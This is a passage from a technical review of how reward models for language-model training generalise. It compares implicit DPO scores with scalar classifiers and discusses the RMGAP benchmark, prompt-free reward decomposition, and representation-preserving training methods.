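If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive and similar contexts raise the score, much as in the explicit model. If the tokens differ but each would fit well in the other's place, p and q are large and ρ tends to be negative, so similar contexts tend to lower the score. In the example, ρ with respect to "yes" is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5 for "yes" itself, and 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3 for "sure". A paraphrase often puts a different but equally suitable word in a similar context. Training on an answer can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase if the answer is good, and raise it if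 the answer is bad.

Real paraphrases also keep some of the original tokens, and the terms for those tokens counteract the harm. The formula shows that the harm is possible, but its size depends on the particular words.

### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model fails completely in one simplified setting. The proof has three main assumptions:

- Hidden representations stay fixed during training.
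- Every training answer is one token long.
- The training pairs are separable, meaning that some head u and some token matrix would each rank all of them correctly.

The learning rate must also be small enough, and the reference model must be the model at the start of training. The test pairs may have any prompts, but their answers are single tokens that never appeared as answers in training.

Under these conditions, both models reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs, and their loss approaches zero. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training. As in the four-token example, training never changes the matrix rows of unseen answers, so any two unseen answers keep equal scores, however good the representations are. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, which gives the 50%.

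After enough training steps, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that a particular vector u* ranks correctly. This u* is the shortest vector for which u* · (h⁺ − h⁻) is at least 1 on every training pair, and the direction of u approaches that of u* as training continues. In the two-dimensional example, with its single training pair, u* is (0.4, 0.2). It ranks the two paraphrases correctly but wrongly puts the "other good answer" below the paraphrase of the bad one. The theorem therefore guarantees success only on test pairs whose representations already place the good answer further along u* than the bad one.

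The result's main limitation is its assumption that answers are one token long. A real answer of 300 tokens shares most of its common words with the training answers, so 50% isn't an estimate of an implicit model's accuracy in use. Training the whole network also changes the representations, which adds architecture-dependent terms to both formulas. Razin and colleagues rely on experiments to show that these terms don't cancel the effect. The failure concerns new answers, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li had proved, under similar conditions, that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same.

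### A paraphrase test with a few fixed sentences

The first experiment on wording stays close to the theory but trains the whole network. Its prompts come from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". Agreement was always the better answer. They trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on answers with new wording, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

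| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. The implicit models could still tell agreement from disagreement, but they almost always ranked them the wrong way round. The theorem predicts only ties, so the reversal must come from the interactions between tokens in longer answers.

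The 2% accuracy may result from the answers' opening words, a cause that Razin and colleagues do not discuss. Two of the four disagreeing answers in training begin with "My judgement", and no agreeing answer begins with "My". Training would therefore make "My" less likely as an opening word. Both paraphrases that agree begin with "My response", so this would lower the scores of the answers that should win. If so, the test confirms that implicit models use token cues, but the 2% figure depends heavily on a handful of sentences, and other paraphrases could have given a much higher accuracy.

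The experimenters also checked the theorem's condition directly for the explicit models by computing u* from the language models' representations before training. For the models already tuned to follow instructions, u* ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. For the others, it ranked about 97% of them correctly.

### Tests on chat and mathematics

In a larger set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used ordinary preference data. They trained both types of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, giving 18 comparisons on every test set. They trained one group on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of mathematical solutions. Each test set had 200 pairs.

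For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found 39 that preserved the meaning. The mathematics and code tests came from RewardBench and RewardMATH. The table gives average pairwise accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
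| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased and translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording and do as well or better when the subject changes. The separate results for the chat-trained models support a more qualified version of this:

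| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On paraphrased answers, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one in all 18 comparisons, but it was not more robust to the change in wording. It was already 10.6 points ahead on the original answers, and paraphrasing lowered both types' accuracy by about the same amount (6.5 and 6.7 points). Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, by 10.7 points in French compared with 3.0 for the implicit models.

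Razin and colleagues suggest that the gap on the original answers arises because new answers from the same source express familiar kinds of content in different words. Even the ordinary test is then partly a test of new wording, which fits their theory. The translation results fit it less well, because translation replaces nearly every word and should have widened the gap. This may be because the explicit models represent French and English answers too differently for the learned head to carry over fully. The implicit models also had less accuracy to lose.

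The RewardBench mathematics results need particular caution because a typeset box marks the correct answers. A reward model can score nearly 100% or nearly 0% by favouring or disfavouring one format. Both of the largest gaps in the experiments appeared on this test set, where explicit models led by 47.3 points after training on RewardMATH and implicit models led by 22.4 points after training on chat. Either gap could reflect what the models learned about format more than how they judge mathematics.

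### Where implicit models do better

With the RewardBench mathematics results excluded, the implicit models' advantage in new domains comes from code. On code, they scored 83.0% against 75.4% for the other type after training on chat, and 74.0% against 60.4% after training on mathematics. On RewardMATH, the chat-trained models of both types were level. The mathematics-trained models scored between 43% and 49% on all four versions of the chat test, so neither type had learned anything useful for it, and the small differences between their scores mean little.

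Lin and colleagues had found that explicit models did better in over 90% of their comparisons on data from other sources. They tested on conversations, web-based answers and summaries, but not on code. The two findings are compatible if the advantage depends on the kind of text.

Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Exact tokens may matter more in code, where one wrong symbol can break a program, and this would favour a score that is sensitive to them. A result in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this. In most of its tests, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, and the two can be very similar. For example, one incorrect answer about Schrödinger's cat differs from the correct one only by saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Models trained with DPO did better on these tests than their counterparts trained as classifiers. Sensitivity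 to wording may therefore be useful when one word changes the meaning, although it is a fault when different words mean the same thing.

### Does an implicit model have to generate in order to verify?

Before this work, researchers had suggested a different cause for the gap, and Lin and colleagues repeat their conjecture that an implicit model has a harder task than an explicit one. Raising an answer's implicit score means raising its probability relative to the reference, so an implicit model seems to learn both to recognise good answers and to write them. An explicit model only has to recognise them, and in many fields checking a solution is much easier than writing a correct one.

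Razin and colleagues answer with a proof by construction. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer to some problem once in a billion attempts. If we multiply the probability of every correct answer by 20 and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, every correct answer scores β ln 20, about 3β, above every incorrect one. The implicit model then ranks all pairs perfectly, but the resulting model still writes a correct answer at most once in 50 million attempts. In general, putting correct answers δ ahead requires their total probability to grow by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

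This refutes the claim that accurate ranking requires the ability to generate. It describes trained models less well, because the factor grows exponentially with the lead. Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01, and the chat models' average training loss was below 0.04, which implies an average lead of more than 3, or 300β. A model that separated all correct answers from all incorrect ones by that much would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e³⁰⁰ and would almost always write one. But training compares only the answers in its pairs, and probability can move to text that appears in none of them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained model learns to rank without learning to generate.

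The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding such a cycle is believed to be hard for large graphs. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The better answer was a valid cycle, and the worse answer was an ordering of the vertices that did not form one. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 such pairs and tested them on 200 more.

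| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit models ranked almost every test pair correctly but wrote no valid cycle for any training or test graph. They were tested on one attempt per graph, so this result doesn't rule out a small ability to generate cycles. Still, the models clearly learned to verify cycles without learning to generate them at any useful rate. They were no less accurate than the explicit models, even though generating is harder than verifying in this task. Their lead of 1.3 points amounts to fewer than three test pairs.

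The task also lacks the difficulty that the token theory describes. All answers use the same ten vertex labels, so a test answer contains no unfamiliar words. An invalid route also goes wrong at an identifiable point, where it joins two vertices that share no edge, and this suits a score summed token by token. The token theory would therefore predict the good result for implicit models.

Two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models do not account for the gap. The explicit score uses only the representation of the complete answer, while the implicit score also depends on representations of unfinished text and on a reference model. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training an explicit model on the average of the representations at every token and an implicit model without a reference. The pattern of results stayed much the same.

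They also tested a reward model that receives the question and the answer, followed by a request to say whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". After training on chat, this model ranked 66.6% of the paraphrased and translated pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for the explicit model and 60.2% for the implicit model. It was trained with a somewhat different loss, so the comparison is less strict than the main one. Still, the result shows that a score can come from a token's probability without the implicit model's weakness, as long as the token is always the same and isn't part of the answer being scored.

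## Reward models that score the answer and neglect the prompt

A reward model receives both the prompt and the answer, but ordinary preference data do not require it to use the prompt. Each prompt usually comes with two answers that appear nowhere else in the data, so the model can fit its training pairs by learning which answers look good in general. LeVine and colleagues had earlier found some evidence of this when they replaced prompts with random words.

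### Two answers and two prompts

*RMGAP*, the test of diverse preferences mentioned above, includes several answers to the question of what armed robbery is. Answer A is a terse, formal definition in two sentences. It suits one prompt, from a person who is preparing legal documents and needs a precise definition. Answer B is long and casual, with an example of someone who "walks into a bank, waves a gun around". It suits another prompt, from a person who has to explain armed robbery to teenagers at a safety workshop.

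Suppose a reward model's score depends only on the answer, and A gets 2 while B gets 1. The model then ranks A above B under both prompts, which is right for the lawyer and wrong for the teenagers. If B scores higher, the reverse is true, so any two unequal scores give the right ranking for exactly one of the two prompts.

A term that depends only on the prompt would cancel when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so the score needs a term that combines prompt and answer. One example is the product of the formality the prompt calls for and the formality of the answer. If formal is +1 and casual is −1, A scores 1 and B scores −1 under the legal prompt, and the scores swap under the workshop prompt.

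Training on both prompts would reveal that the model ignores the prompt. If A scores d higher than B whatever the prompt, the average loss is ½[−ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d)]. This is lowest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, the same as guessing. If the data contain only the legal prompt, the loss approaches zero as d grows, and no training example has A as the wrong choice.

### Swapping and deleting prompts

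To see how much existing models depend on the prompt, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested QRM-Llama3-8B on two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and measured again how far the better answer's score exceeded the worse one's. These leads stayed centred on their original values.

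This test may overstate the problem. A randomly chosen prompt is usually unrelated to both answers, so there is no correct ranking, and a clearer or more accurate answer could reasonably still score somewhat higher.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the reward model's input. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained for mathematics wrote several solutions to each problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model picked one. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems.

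| Solutions per problem | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

Without a reward model, accuracy was 64.4%. Using the reward model to select from 16 solutions therefore raised accuracy by 2.1 points when it was given the question and by 1.7 points when it was not. But the reward model did use the question when it had one. Its scores changed more when Xu and colleagues paired a solution with a different question, and most when they put random numbers into the original question.

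A mathematical solution often restates its problem, and an algebra error is visible without the question. A reward model may therefore hardly need the question to choose among solutions to the same problem. Ranking the same answers differently when the prompt changes is harder.

### How RMGAP is built

*RMGAP* tests that requirement with 1,097 instances in four domains: chat (397), writing (253), reasoning (225) and safety (222). The reasoning questions come from mathematics and coding tests. The safety questions sound dangerous but are harmless, and the benchmark excludes refusals, so this domain doesn't test whether a reward model scores a refusal higher when refusing is the better answer.

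For each instance, language models write four answers to an existing question, with roughly the same content but in different styles. A style has five dimensions (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure) with five levels each, and any two of the four styles must differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then reads all four answers and, for each one, writes a prompt describing a situation in which that answer fits best. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 per instance.

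Two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, checked the answers and prompts, and GPT-5.1 resolved their disagreements. An instance had to average at least 7 out of 10 on how well its prompts favoured the intended answers, and meet similar thresholds for quality and for agreement in content. Software checked the mathematical results and ran the code. People inspected a random 20% of instances, but *RMGAP* gives no figure for how often they agreed with the labels.

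The benchmark has three measures. Pairwise accuracy compares the intended answer with each of the other three. Best-of-four accuracy gives credit only if the intended answer beats all three. Consistency is the share of cases in which the three versions of a prompt produce exactly the same ranking of all four answers. A reward model that ignores the prompt would get these results:

| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
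|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking each time | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| One fixed ranking for all prompts | 50% | 25% | 100% |

High consistency is therefore no merit by itself, since a model that never uses the prompt would have a perfect score.

### Results on RMGAP

The benchmark's results cover 24 configurations, some of which use the same language model in different ways. The table shows a selection, with averages that weight the four domains equally.

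| Model | How it scores | Pairwise | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judge, ranks all four | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 67.99% | 46.62% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Scalar | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Judge, ranks all four | 50.08% | 24.88% |
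| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 50.01% | 25.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Judge, grades from 1 to 10 | 30.00% | 9.59% |

The best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, is about 20 points above chance, and the best model on the stricter measure picks the wrong answer about half the time. Any two answers in an instance can be ranked under each of the two prompts written for them. If a model ranks a share b of these answer pairs correctly under both prompts and a share n wrongly under both, its accuracy is ½ + (b − n)/2. For the model with the best pairwise accuracy, b − n is therefore about 0.40. If n is close to zero, this model correctly reverses its ranking for about 40% of answer pairs and ranks the same answer higher under both prompts for the other 60%. Under the same assumption, the Tulu model trained with DPO would correctly reverse its ranking for about 11% of pairs.

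Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the worst score, 30%, which is below chance, but ties could explain this without any preference for unsuitable answers. A judge that grades in whole numbers produces many ties, and the scoring rule counts every tie as an error. A judge with no real ability would score 30% if 40% of its comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.08% when it had to rank the answers without ties.

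The judges are also at a disadvantage because their instructions list relevance, accuracy and helpfulness as criteria, but not whether the style suits the reader. They might do better if told to consider the intended audience.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B kept its ranking across all three phrasings in 57.95% of cases, and no configuration exceeded 60.4%. This is evidence that scalar models don't ignore the prompt completely, because a model that did would give each answer a fixed score and keep its ranking in 100% of cases. However, the models respond partly to the prompt's wording rather than to what it requests. A trivial change can also swap two answers with nearly equal scores and alter an otherwise stable ranking.

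Judges that ranked all four answers at once were much less consistent. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 16.34% on consistency, despite matching the best scalar model's accuracy, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1.64%. *RMGAP* attributes this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in one step. The evaluation also shuffled the answers before each ranking, so part of the inconsistency may come from their order rather than the rephrased prompt.

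The best scalar model scored about 73% on chat and safety, 67.69% on writing and 65.85% on reasoning. The benchmark paper attributes the low reasoning score to the four answers differing less, because derivations and code leave less room for style.

### Labels written by language models

Language models wrote the prompts and answers in *RMGAP* and did most of the checking. *RMGAP* acknowledges that the text may share patterns that human writing lacks, and that reward models could rank differently on real users' requests.

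One prompt in the armed robbery instance calls for a detailed legal analysis of the elements of the offence, the methods offenders typically use and the social reasons for severe penalties. The intended answer lists the elements but hardly discusses the other two. This can happen because the answers existed before the prompts. The intended answer may still be the best of the four, but by a smaller margin than the label implies, and some labels may be wrong.

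A prompt written by someone who can see the answer may also share vocabulary with that answer. A reward model could then match words instead of judging what the reader needs, which would make the benchmark too easy. Mislabelled items would have the opposite effect and lower a good model's score. A human accuracy figure would help separate these effects, but *RMGAP* doesn't provide one, so it's unclear how close to 100% a careful reader would come.

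### Splitting the reward into two parts

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new prompts or labels. They write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

The prompt-free part of an answer's score, r_free, is the same under every prompt, while the prompt-related part, r_related, depends on both the prompt and the answer. Since preferences depend only on differences in score, the method estimates the two parts of the score gap between two answers. Δr(x) is the full gap under prompt x, and Δr_free is its prompt-free part.

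An answer's average score over many prompts can be a very poor estimate of the prompt-free part. In an example by Mao and colleagues, one answer scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on those rare prompts and 1 on the rest. The first answer averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second wins on 99.9% of prompts. Scores on different prompts have no common scale, so the method averages preference probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

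The derivation uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, and mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. A preference drawn from the prompt-related part should share no information with the model's average preference over prompts. Among the splits that satisfy this, the method takes the one whose prompt-related preference has the highest entropy, which rules out a useless split where that preference is always the same. Mao and colleagues prove that a split is optimal if, for every pair of answers,

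average over x of σ(Δr(x) − Δr_free) = ½

After subtraction of the prompt-free gap, the remaining preference favours neither answer on average.

Suppose a reward model scores answer A above answer B by 3 under the legal prompt and by 1 under the workshop prompt, and both prompts have equal weight. Then Δr_free = 2, because subtracting it leaves prompt-related gaps of +1 and −1, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average ½. These gaps rank the answers correctly under both prompts, but the model still gets the workshop prompt wrong because its general preference for A is twice as large as the effect of the prompt.

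For real data, a binary search finds the value of Δr_free at which the average above equals ½. The search works because the average falls steadily as Δr_free rises. It requires the reward model's scores under several prompts but no second model.

The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each prompt. In principle, the weight should reflect how likely the model was to generate these two answers from that prompt. Developers can calculate this if they have access to the model that generated the answers. When that model is unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly sampled prompts.

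The choice of p can matter a great deal. Suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 0 under every other prompt, so the preference depends entirely on the prompt. The method assigns 1.5 of the gap to the prompt-free part with p = 0.5, and about 2.8 with p = 0.9. At p = 1, it counts the whole gap as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues call a pessimistic estimate.

### Selecting the training pairs

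The split guides training but doesn't change how the finished model scores answers. At each step, the method samples preference pairs and calculates the preferred answer's lead over the other in the prompt-free part of the score. It updates the model on pairs where this lead is below a threshold and returns the rest to the dataset, where they can be sampled again a limited number of times. It sets the threshold by dividing recent leads into a low and a high group and smoothing the boundary between them with a moving average.

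A pair has a negative prompt-free lead when the model's general preference favours the worse answer. If the model has begun to reward length, the better answer in these pairs is often the shorter one, so training on them counteracts that tendency.

Mao and colleagues first tried this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on deliberately distorted versions of SHP, an open preference dataset. In one version, the better answer was longer in 80% of pairs. Selecting pairs raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%.

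The other version is closer to the armed robbery example. It adds copies of half the pairs, with the preference reversed and a request for the shortest or longest possible answer added to the end of the prompt. A model trained on the original data scored 52.0% on RewardBench. Ordinary training on the mixture lowered this to 46.4%, and training on selected pairs gave 51.6%. Selecting pairs recovered most of the loss, but Mao and colleagues note that it favoured the original pairs, which are harder to learn. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the model learned to follow the length requests.

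They then trained larger reward models on undistorted data and compared the method with RRM, an earlier remedy that adds mismatched prompts and answers to the training set. The table gives average RewardBench scores over three runs.

| Base model | Training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 RLHFlow pairs | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 300,000 RLHFlow pairs | 66% | 70% | 75% |
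| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

The gains of 9 or 10 points over ordinary training are well above the variation of 1 to 4 points between runs. But the starting score was well below ArmoRM's on the same test, so these results don't show how much the method would improve a strong reward model.

The reward model also chose better answers. When the Llama reward model trained on SHP chose the best of 32 answers, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat answers, rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. RRM reached 41.1%.

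It is less clear that better use of the prompt caused these gains. RewardBench gives each pair of answers only one prompt, so a model can score higher by learning better general preferences. The selection also favours pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by a small margin, and extra training on difficult pairs might help regardless of why they are difficult. When p is near 1, the prompt-free gap is almost the full gap, and the method becomes ordinary selection of difficult pairs. Mao and colleagues did not compare their method with selection by the full gap. Scores on *RMGAP* before and after selection would provide more direct evidence of whether the model uses the prompt better.

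### When a prompt-free preference is legitimate

A reward model needs some preferences that don't depend on the prompt. Readers nearly always want clear sentences, consistent reasoning and true statements. When a prompt doesn't indicate what style its writer wants, the style most people prefer is a sensible guess.

Relevance to the prompt can't replace these general qualities. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a prompt decoder to help a reward model separate content from style. The decoder could distinguish preferred answers from versions rewritten in another style with up to 87.7% accuracy, but it could distinguish them from rejected answers only about half the time, no better than guessing.

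The right general standard depends on what people will ask. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tells its judges to ignore tone, formatting, length and even language, and to assess only the content. This is reasonable for a factual question with no stated audience. For the armed robbery prompts, however, judges would be ignoring most of what makes one answer more suitable than another, and the instruction would be wrong for a user who asks for a reply in French.

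The decomposition can't separate good general preferences from bad ones, because a preference for accuracy and a preference for length both end up in the prompt-free part. Selecting pairs by that part may therefore postpone some useful training on accuracy along with the harmful training on length. Mao and colleagues limit this problem by returning the postponed pairs to the dataset and continuing to use the full score.

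A general preference does harm when it outweighs a legitimate request in the prompt. In the numerical example, the formal answer's lead of 2 would be acceptable if the workshop prompt shifted the gap by more than 2 in the other direction, but the prompt shifts it by only 1. Other preferences should hold under almost any prompt. For example, an answer that reveals a stranger's passport number should score badly whatever reason the user gives.

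## Training methods that preserve the language model's representation

Razin and colleagues found that a scalar reward model generalises only as well as its hidden representations allow, but they assumed that these representations stay fixed, and ordinary training changes them. A preference dataset covers a much narrower range of prompts and answers than the huge variety of text from which a language model learns its representations. Several training methods are based on the hypothesis that pretrained representations are useful for judging many kinds of answer, and that fitting a narrow set of preferences distorts them.

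The reward head adds to the risk because it normally starts with random weights. Ananya Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, with a proof and experiments on image models, that training a whole pretrained network together with a randomly initialised head can damage features that would have worked on unfamiliar data.

For example, suppose a representation is a single number, h = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂, where e₁ is evidence of quality found in chat answers and e₂ is evidence of quality found in mathematical answers. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. The score is u × h, and the head u happens to start at −2. In every training pair, e₁ is 1 higher for the better answer, and e₂ is the same for both. Training stops when the better answer scores 3 higher than the other.

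| What training changes | u | b₁ | b₂ | Lead on chat pairs | Lead on a mathematical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Head only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Head and network | −2.2 | −1.4 | 1 | 3 | −2.2 |

When only the head learns, its weight u changes sign, and what the model learns from chat also applies to mathematics. When the network learns as well, the slope for b₁ is proportional to u and the slope for u is proportional to b₁, so b₁ moves faster at first and changes sign instead of u. The training pairs contain no mathematical evidence, so b₂ stays at 1. The model therefore ranks every chat pair correctly but every mathematical pair wrongly. The starting value of −2 for u is unfavourable. If u started at 0, the model would rank the mathematical pair correctly, but with a lead of 1.6 instead of 3.

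Freezing the network avoids this damage, but a frozen network can't learn any distinction that its representations lack.

### Keeping the language-model head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, let the network learn but restrict how it changes. Their model keeps the language-model head, which predicts the next token, beside the new reward head, and both heads read the same hidden representations. The combined loss is

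L = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × L_text

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the text loss depends on the probability π(y⁺ | x) that the language-model head gives to the preferred answer:

L_text = −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺ | x))

With the reward loss alone, the network could overwrite anything that doesn't help separate the training pairs. The text loss prevents this because the representations must still support writing a good answer. In the example above, reversing b₁ would spoil the language-model head's predictions. The reward loss makes the network adapt its original representations, which were suited to writing but not to ranking.

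The default settings are α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The text loss is large enough to matter even with a weight of 0.01. If an answer's log-probability is −200, its text loss is about 20 and adds 0.2 to the total, while the reward loss of a model with no preference is 0.69. For such an answer, L_text is almost exactly −β ln π, so the usual text loss, −ln π, with a weight of 0.001 should have nearly the same effect. It did about as well in the paper's tests.

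Yang and colleagues derive the extra loss by setting the reward model against an adversarial policy, which is optimized for high scores while staying close to a reference model. The best such policy has the same formula as in the derivation of DPO, and substituting it yields a DPO loss plus a loss on the preferred answers. But the derivation ties the policy to the reward model by a formula, while the actual method gives the language model a separate head. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

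The main experiments trained Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The out-of-distribution tests were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between answers to a fixed set of questions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
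|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen network | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen network | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
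| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Reward models trained with the text loss on 40,000 pairs did better on both out-of-distribution tests than those trained without it on 400,000 pairs. On Unified-Feedback, the models trained on 400,000 pairs did slightly better.

The frozen network directly tests the distortion hypothesis, with mixed results. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training scored 3.7 points lower than the frozen network on HHH-Alignment but matched it on MT-Bench. With 400,000 pairs, ordinary training scored higher on every benchmark. Some change to the representations is therefore necessary, and any harm it causes appears mainly when data are scarce.

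Averaging the scores of three ordinary reward models narrowed the difference. With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it fell further behind, scoring 72.2% and 71.1%.

The largest gain was on RewardBench, where the average rose from 68.2% to 78.3% with Mistral-7B as the base model and 40,000 training pairs. About six of those points come from the reasoning category, which rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. That category includes the mathematical pairs whose correct answers all have a typeset box. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions and has no text loss, raised the same category to 79.7%, so this part of the gain is weak evidence that preserving the representation helps. With 400,000 pairs, the average rose only from 76.3% to 79.5%.

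### Anchoring a strong model that learns from a weak one

Preserving representations may matter more when the labels are unreliable. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training as a small-scale version of a problem developers expect to face, in which people have to supervise models more capable than they are. They trained a strong model on labels from a weak model and tested whether the strong model outperformed the weak one.

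Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied this to reward models and tested them on datasets other than the one used in training. They split each dataset's training pairs in half. The weak teacher trained on the original labels of one half, then estimated the probability q that the first answer is better for each pair in the other half. The strong student trained only on those probabilities. The teacher and student were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B in one model family, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in the other. Three datasets concerned helpfulness and three harmlessness. They tested each student on all three datasets in its category.

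To limit distortion, they add a penalty called an anchor. A frozen copy of the original strong model processes the same answers during training. If p is the student's probability that the first answer is better, the loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + λ(D₁ + D₂)

D₁ and D₂ measure how far the representations of the two answers have moved from those in the frozen copy. Each is the squared difference between the two models' last-layer representations, averaged over the coordinates and over the answer's tokens, but not the prompt's. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty is weak. If every coordinate moved by 10, it would add 0.02 to the loss.

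Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets, benefit most. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Student, anchored | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Strong model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

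In Le and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary student's improvement over its teacher transferred to unseen datasets. Across both model families, the student beat its teacher in 22 of 24 comparisons on those datasets. Its average lead was 2.4 points on unseen datasets and 1.2 points on the training dataset. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that students can look successful on their training dataset but fail to transfer to others.

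The failure appears when the student is compared with a strong model trained on the test dataset's own labels. The ordinary student trailed such a model by 1.0 points on the dataset it was trained on and by 6.4 on the others. A student trained on the original labels instead of the weak ones still trailed by 5.2 points on the other datasets. The weak labels therefore lowered performance by roughly one point both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and the change of dataset caused most of the out-of-distribution loss.

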